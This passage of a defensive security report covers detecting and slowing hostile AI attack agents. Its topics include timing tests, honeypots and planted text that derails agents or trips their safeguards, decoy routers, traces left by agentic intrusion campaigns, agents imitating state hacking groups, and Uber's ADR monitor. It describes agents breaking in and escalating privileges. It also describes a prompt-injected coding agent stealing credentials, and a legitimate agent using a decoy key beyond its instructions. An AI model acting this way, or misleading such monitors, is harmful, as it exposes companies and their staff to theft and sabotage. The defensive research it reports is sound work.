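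2. The server measured how long the reply took. The researchers' own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and detected eight possible agents. One of them often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person. The timing test can't replace the first test because most ordinary bots also answered within 1.7 seconds.

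Response time is now an even weaker sign that an attacker is an AI agent. The suspected agent in the marimo intrusion of 10 May left 8 to 22 seconds between its last blocks of commands, so it would have looked human by the 2024 standard. Models that reason at length before acting can be just as slow.

Other researchers used planted text to obstruct the attacker. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, which runs decoy services that look easy to break into, such as a login page with a revealing database error. When an agent gets in, the decoy replies with instructions that derail its attack. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented CHeaT, which hides real assets from models, plants honeytokens and sets traps in ordinary text files. Its designers tested it on 11 practice machines, according to their *USENIX Security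 ’25 Artifact Appendix*.

Fixed text of this kind seems to have limited effect on newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six common tactics, including some from these two projects, on six models. On average, the planted material influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes planted text that stops an agent by mentioning a topic that triggers the safeguards of the model or its provider, rather than by giving the model an order. In 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator rights fell from 57% to 5% when one secret contained such text. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to zero. However, Tracebit had to choose different topics for different models and did not test models whose safeguards had been removed. An operator who can switch models, as SecFlow's can,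 might continue with another one.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of honeypot that identifies the model behind an agent without using planted orders or forbidden topics. The decoy service withholds what the agent wants until the agent supplies information. For example, it may require a written reason for a change before releasing fake keys. Models word their answers differently, and this wording, together with any model name the agent gave, identified the right one of 15 models about 90% of the time. A company could use this to judge whether two intrusions involved the same software, though not who was behind them.

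### Slowing and diverting an agent

The latest results suggest that decoys can also take up a lot of an agent's time. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reports on 773 runs with seven models in a test cloud account. It compares ordinary decoys with nine kinds of trap, including a slow recovery service and encrypted files that take substantial work to open.

| Measure | Ordinary decoys | All nine traps added |
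|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Runs that reached an objective within two hours | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Average running time with OpenAI's Astra | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |

Astra succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs despite the traps, accounting for 8 of the 13 successes. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Against the strongest attackers, traps mainly cause delays. The encrypted files delayed GLM's first success from an average of 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still succeeded every time. Even 31 minutes may help only a company whose software responds automatically, since AISI's staff needed up to an hour.

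Wang and colleagues found that decoys last longer if they grow as the agent explores. Their system generates new files and services that fit what the agent has already seen. The agents spent about half of their actions on these decoys, and none of the four models broke into any of the 15 real applications in three attempts each. *AgentTrap* (2026) also adapts its answers but had a much smaller effect, reducing successful attacks on the real target from 95.8% to 79.2%.

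Both systems leave the real target within reach. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, move the attacker instead:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, plans decoys and predicts where attacks are likely.
2. A router watches each visitor. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the router classes the visitor as an attacker.
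3. The router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets.

| Attacker and test | Real application compromised, no defence | With decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

In the ARTEX tests, many exploits still worked, but only on the copy. Across the 40 tasks, the router usually recognised ARTEX within six requests. Attacks on predicted weak points triggered more than half of those recognitions and decoys triggered 14 of 31, so decoys account for only part of the router's success. Roh and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the attacker at the same moment would have worked as well.

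The router's weakness is that it must link requests from the same visitor. In the experiments these links were certain to be correct, but a router that identified visitors by IP address would have treated almost every cloud request in the marimo intrusion of 10 May as coming from a new visitor.

### When the attacker suspects a decoy

Models can learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed their typical signs, compared with 19% without the list. Tracebit concedes that AI can quickly spot decoys that don't match their surroundings or that nobody has used for six months. A company therefore has to name decoys like its real assets and renew them regularly. A fake key on a real, busy server is probably harder to recognise than an entirely fake server.

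Suspecting that decoys are present also hinders attackers. In the Tularosa study, professional human testers attacked a simulated network, and some were told that it might contain decoys. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that both real decoys and the warning hindered the testers' progress, and that those who believed deception was in use were more likely to be confused and doubt themselves.

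Tracebit found something similar with models. According to hrbrmstr, merely telling them that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. In the October tests, a fake security report labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the models then reached an objective in only 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40, because the agents avoided targets they could have exploited. This conflicts with the Horizon3.ai study, in which models attacked traps they had recognised. The live tests are the better guide to an intrusion, because the agents had to act on their suspicions.

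### Accidents and a company's own agents

Staff and ordinary software sometimes touch decoys by accident. An inventory scan connects to every machine, including the fake one, and an engineer looking for a lost password may open a fake one. Suppose Larkfield has one real intrusion a year and 12 accidental touches. An alert then has a 1 in 13, or 8%, chance of being real. Given the costs worked out earlier, that is high enough to justify pausing the build pipeline automatically but not blocking all administrators, which requires 9%. If Larkfield cuts the accidents to three a year, the chance rises to 25%, which justifies blocking the administrators too.

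Most of these accidents are avoidable. Backup programs copy decoy keys but don't use them, so a key that triggers an alert only when used causes few false alarms. For decoy machines, Larkfield can exempt its scanner's usual connections but still raise an alert if the scanner tries to log in. After their tests, Roh and colleagues ran an ordinary web crawler 117 times, and it was never classed as an attacker. However, it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything.

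A company's own AI agents are a harder problem because they may use decoys, which legitimate users are expected to leave alone. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a decoy key it found, and lost its access. The block applied only to that agent and would have expired after 15 minutes, which seems a sensible limit for a response that may hit the wrong target. In a separate cloud test, a similar block took effect within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy, while all 100 requests from another client went through.

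Planted text may also stop or mislead a helpful agent that reads it. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects only models the company doesn't use, and argues that an agent doing a specific job is less likely than an intruder to read every secret. But many companies use several models, and their security tools may read the text too. Hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because they contained attack code, and text designed to trigger safeguards could cause the same problem during an investigation. The alert should therefore record who read the decoy without copying its contents into the log. Plain decoys avoid these problems, which is a good reason to start with them.

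### Legal limits on striking back

A company can generally put false data on its own systems and record who uses it, but accessing an attacker's computer can break the law. Mantis has a mode that leads the attacking agent to compromise its operator's machine, and another project hides code in files for the intruder to copy to their computer and run. Pasquini and colleagues, two of whom helped design Mantis, say such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers, with no general exception for victims of an attack. Many other countries have similar laws.

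The attacking computer may also belong to another victim. The agents that entered Hugging Face worked from a stranger's cloud container, and Volt Typhoon relays its traffic through hacked home routers. Damaging those machines would hurt their owners and might barely inconvenience the attacker.

The same caution applies to stolen credentials. *AgentTrap* got attacking agents to reveal their keys to AI services in 18.8% of runs. In a real attack the key might belong to another company, as it did when ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's AI keys. The defender shouldn't log in with the key to investigate, but can report it to the AI provider, which can revoke it and warn its owner.

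## Telling hostile agents from a company's own

A company's own AI agents can set off a decoy by mistake, and they trigger many other alarms because they work much like attack agents. A coding agent at Larkfield reads whole repositories, calls a dozen services in a minute, retries whatever fails and uses a developer's credentials. Machine speed was a useful warning sign when only people did this work, but *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at the transport company Uber alone. Attackers also use the same products as employees. IT Brew reports that the operator whose agent exposed its own files to Unit 42 had used Claude Code to test connections.

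Suppose Larkfield's staff start 200 agent sessions a day, and one hostile agent gets in each year. A detector that recognised every agent would raise 73,001 alerts a year, only one of them for a hostile agent. On a web server where Larkfield runs no agents, the same detector would flag only the hostile one. Detecting agents is therefore most useful where a company knows that none of its own should be running.

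### Traces from more than ten campaigns

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) gives the most detailed list of such signs, drawn from Unit 42's review of more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the attackers got in through flawed web applications and installed web shells, small programs that run commands sent to them over the web. A person set the objective, and an agent did most of the rest.

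The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was working and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. Averages over longer periods hide this difference. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or about one every ten seconds. Another campaign involved more than 8,000 commands in 12 days, or about one every two minutes. An alarm should therefore measure the gaps between commands, because a daily total could look like a busy administrator's work.

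The agents also had a recognisable writing style. In every campaign they put section headers between groups of commands, and in more than half of the campaigns their scripts contained notes explaining what they were doing and why. They recovered quickly from errors. One tried five ways in a row to gain higher privileges. When the older version of a cloud machine's metadata service rejected another agent's request for credentials, the agent got them from the newer version.

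Unit 42's investigation of the ten-hour ransomware intrusion adds several traces: leftover program caches, paired folders, parallel logins, refused requests that succeed moments later, and sudden use of AI models by an identity that had no reason to use them. The agents wrote notes to each other in Markdown, a simple format for structured text. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* reports that similar files held the record of the attack in the 2025 espionage campaign. CyberInsider reports that the agents in the credential theft Google investigated used such files as playbooks.

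### Which traces will last

How long a trace stays useful depends on what produces it.

| Trace | Depends mainly on | Do a company's own agents leave it? | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover caches and paired folders | The tool | Sometimes | No |
| Headers, comments and reasoning notes | The model's habits | Yes, constantly | For some models |
| Notes passed between sessions | The tool and the model's limited memory | Yes | Probably, but often on the attacker's own machine |
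| Bursts of commands and parallel logins | The tool and the model's speed | Yes | Where attackers are in a hurry |
| Refusals followed by a success | The task, because an intruder must find out what works | Yes, mostly on familiar systems | Yes |
| First use of a secret, followed by entry to a new system | The task | Seldom, if the agent's job is narrow | Yes |
| Model use by an unexpected identity | The attacker's decision to use the victim's models | When someone sets up a new agent | While stolen access is worth having |

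An attacker who switches tools no longer leaves the old tool's traces, and attackers now have several tools to choose from. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, another open-source framework. A rule that looks for files left by ARTEX may miss an intruder who uses Cairn.

A model's habits may last longer, because many tools run on the same few models, but a new model can change them suddenly. Mistakes are also becoming rarer. Faisal reports that the agent AWS caught on a decoy server took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It chose the tool that returned cloud credentials 348 milliseconds after reading the list of tools, fast enough that a prepared program may have made the choice.

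Traces of the task should last longest, because any intruder with a stolen key has to find out what it gives access to. The short-lived traces still help investigators after an attack, and a rule that checks for reasoning notes on a server without agents takes almost no resources to run.

### Agents that imitate state groups

Analysts also try to link intruders to known groups, usually by comparing the techniques in an intrusion with each group's profile in ATT&CK. *Synthetic APTs* tests whether an agent can copy such a profile. The researchers, led from the company Alias Robotics, told Claude Opus 4.6 to act as one of five state groups, with instructions based on the group's public ATT&CK page. A defending agent had 30 minutes to prepare. They tested each group on two networks and against two defending models, which made 20 experiments of about six hours each.

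The attackers won all ten experiments on a company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. All ten on a more strictly divided military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The researchers then compared the techniques from the company network with the official profiles:

| Group imitated | Country | Techniques observed | Techniques also in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
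| APT29, or Midnight Blizzard | Russia | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 (55%) |

*Synthetic APTs* concludes that such agents could plausibly pass for the real groups. The percentages somewhat overstate the resemblance, because the agents' instructions were based on the same profiles the researchers used to grade them. Many techniques also appear in several groups' profiles, so a stricter test would also grade each agent against groups it was not imitating.

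The imitation was weaker in other respects. All five agents opened with the same scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten company experiments, they took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing machines, and used it to control other machines, a tactic in none of the profiles. None of them disguised its traffic or erased its traces, though APT29 is known for long, quiet stays. They were detected mainly through network scans and failed logins, after 8 minutes to more than two hours, but three were never caught.

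A rule that detects a single technique, such as copying the directory database, works no matter who uses the technique. A rule that raises an alert only when several techniques match APT29's profile is much less reliable. Anyone can now imitate that profile from a public web page, and the real APT29 might stop matching it if it used an agent that behaved differently. A company should therefore base containment on the access an intruder has gained, and identify the intruder later.

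### Behavioural twins on workstations

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ask whether software on a Windows laptop can find agents that employees run without approval. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough. A program that contacts an ordinary software library could make the same connections at the same times, and start the same programs, as an agent that repeatedly contacts a model and then runs a command. They call two such programs behavioural twins.

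A program's behavior is everything it does, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections. Its identity is its name and the names of the services it contacts. Two programs are twins if they have the same behavior but different identities. When a hostile agent has a harmless twin, a detector that looks only at behavior has to give both the same answer, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin.

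The program Agent Detector combines behaviour with identity to find agents. It looks for a process that contacts a known model service and starts a command shell, and it checks configuration files, installed software and records of past use. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services. It runs every hour, takes about 154 milliseconds each time, and does not read prompts or answers. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

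Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 agents written for the test, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times. They compared it with two rules based only on processes and connections. Both rules flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these workloads and detected each agent in most of that agent's five runs.

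The test was too small to give a useful false positive rate for a whole company, and it showed some clear gaps:

- Many model providers share network addresses with unrelated sites. Agent Detector can then identify the provider only while Windows remembers the name it looked up, which is one to five minutes.
- It saw an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan out of three. Eight hourly scans would find such an agent 96% of the time if the scans were independent, but an agent that runs once for five minutes has only an 8% chance of being active during one.
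- It missed agents inside Windows' built-in Linux environment and agents that reached a model through an unknown relay.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the argument about twins only rules out telling exact twins apart by their behaviour. Real agents and scripts may differ in finer details, such as the way a model's answer arrives in small pieces. Their experiment shows only that two simple rules failed.

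Agent Detector would have missed most of the attack agents in this year's intrusions, because their models ran outside the victims' networks. When commands arrive through a web shell or a stolen key, no company laptop needs to contact a model. The detector helps defenders mainly by listing the company's own agents, which makes an unexplained one easier to notice. It can't show whether an approved agent is doing what it should.

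### How ADR investigates agent activity

ADR, the system that Li and colleagues built at Uber, tackles that second problem by comparing what an agent does with what its user asked for. Every hour, a sensor on each computer reads the session files that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep. From these it reconstructs the user's request, the agent's reasoning, the tools it called and the results. Two tiers then examine each session:

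1. A language model screens the session quickly. It closes clearly harmless ones and passes on anything doubtful.
2. A second model investigates the rest. It can read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known attacks and check company policy.

If someone asks an agent to summarize a support ticket and the agent reads private login keys, ordinary endpoint software records only that a file was read. ADR can detect that the request gave the agent no reason to read that file.

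Li and colleagues tested the system on 302 tasks, of which 42 were attacks. It caught 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three earlier detectors caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms each. ADR's results varied greatly by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Caught by ADR |
|---|---|
| Getting around security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 |
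| Gaining entry and running code | 13 of 19 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Abusing permissions | 1 of 5 |

The last row is the most relevant to privilege creep. An agent that misuses rights it already has does nothing that looks forbidden, and ADR missed four of the five such attacks. Five is a small sample, but a company should not rely on a second model to make up for excessive permissions.

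The cheap first tier also dismisses some attacks that the second model would have caught. Without it, ADR caught about 34 attacks instead of 28, with two false alarms, and the cost per task rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents. Investigating all 200 of Larkfield's daily sessions would cost about $6 a day, so a small company could reasonably skip the screening.

ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be just over 1%, which would mean more than 100 false alerts a day at Uber's volume. In live use, 49% of its alerts were false, often because a session involved a large, complex codebase. Another 17% came from harmless activity such as authorised security tests. The remaining 34% were real problems, mostly employees' agents sending passwords or keys outside the company. Li and colleagues report these shares but not the number of alerts, so the workload for analysts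 is unclear. They tested ADR against intruders only in exercises.

ADR often reported an exposed key only after the key had left the company, so Uber added a filter that checks each prompt for keys before the coding agent sends it. Of the 212 credentials the filter flagged, 206 were real. It uses fixed patterns rather than a language model, which works well because keys are easy to recognise.

### A separate identity and purpose for each agent

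ADR has to work out an agent's purpose from its session files. A company can make this easier by recording the purpose in advance. Each approved agent gets its own account, an owner, a short description of its job, and only the rights the job needs. The company then logs every tool call with the agent's name, the person who started it, and the task.

Suppose Larkfield has an agent called "helpdesk" that drafts replies to dentists. It may read support tickets and help pages and write drafts. One morning the log contains these calls:

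| Time | Person and task | Tool call | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Priya, ticket 4812 | Read ticket 4812 | Allowed, and fits the task |
| 10:02:13 | Priya, ticket 4812 | Search the help pages | Allowed, and fits the task |
| 10:02:14 | Priya, ticket 4812 | Read 900 other tickets | Allowed, but does not fit the task |
| 10:02:15 | Priya, ticket 4812 | Read the build pipeline's key | Refused |
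| 10:02:16 | None | Read ticket 4813 | No task: someone may have stolen the agent's credential |

The calls all come at machine speed, so Larkfield could not tell them apart by timing. A fixed list of permissions is enough to block the request for the key. Blocking the reads of the 900 tickets is harder, because the agent needs to read tickets. Larkfield could limit it to the ticket that Priya opened, or have a model check whether the calls fit the task.

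If the agent had used Priya's own account, the log would have shown its actions as hers. The shared credential on OpenAI's package server caused a similar problem. A separate account also lets staff stop an agent without locking out its user. A declared purpose stays the same until someone changes it, while a baseline can drift.

The evidence for this remedy is still indirect. In the ADR tests, removing access to company policies barely changed the detection rate, but removing access to the tools' source code reduced the attacks caught from 28 to 24. Those policies were general rules for the whole company, so removing them reveals little about the effect of defining a specific purpose for each agent. The results do suggest that a written description is not enough unless the company also checks what the tools actually do.

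Checking Uber's 10,000 agent sessions a day would cost about $240 a day, or $88,000 a year, before paying any analysts, if live sessions cost as much to check as the test tasks. The prompts and reasoning in these sessions can also reveal a great deal about employees. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, removes secrets where it can and lets only security staff see them. With today's tools, checking is harder because a tool call often arrives without the request that led to it. Li and colleagues suggest adding a field for that request to the Model Context Protocol.

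Keeping the inventory current may be the largest cost, because agents also write scripts and set up other agents. Canale and Soulis model this growth. Let each employee who uses an agent create *r* unapproved programs a month, let the company retire a share *d* of the existing ones, and let the existing ones create new programs at a rate *k*. If *d* is larger than *k*, the number per employee settles at

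*r* / (*d* − *k*).

With *r* at 0.5, *d* at 15% and *k* at 10%, that is 10 programs per employee, or 4,000 at Larkfield. If Larkfield retired only 5% of them a month, the number would keep growing. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured *k*. But they suggest that a company should first register the agents that hold powerful credentials, because it may never finish registering the rest. Strict rules can also drive staff towards unapproved agents, which is one reason Agent Detector shows a notice and leaves the agent running.

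### When an approved agent is hijacked

A separate identity does not protect an agent from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Li and colleagues replayed one such attack in a controlled test. A malicious email was automatically turned into a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When a developer's coding agent read the ticket, it followed the instructions, collecting credentials from local files and sending them out. The agent was approved and was working for a real employee at its normal speed.

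ADR flagged the hidden instructions, the credential access and the transfer. On a public prompt-injection benchmark, it caught all 38 attacks and raised 3 false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. But the defending models read the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker may try to mislead them too. Li and colleagues list this as a risk and retest the system before changing a model or prompt. The model that triaged alerts at Hugging Face misjudged their severity even without such interference.

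Narrow access rights limit the damage if every check fails. A hijacked "helpdesk" agent could not leak the pipeline's key, because it could not read the key. It could still put one dentist's details into a reply to another, since its job includes reading those details and writing replies. Larkfield may therefore want a person to approve actions like sending a reply outside the company before the agent takes them.

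To contain the hijack, staff also have to remove the ticket that caused it. If they only suspend the agent's account and end its sessions, the agent may follow the same instructions when it restarts. The log of tool calls shows which other agents have read the ticket, so staff can check those agents before they go back to work.
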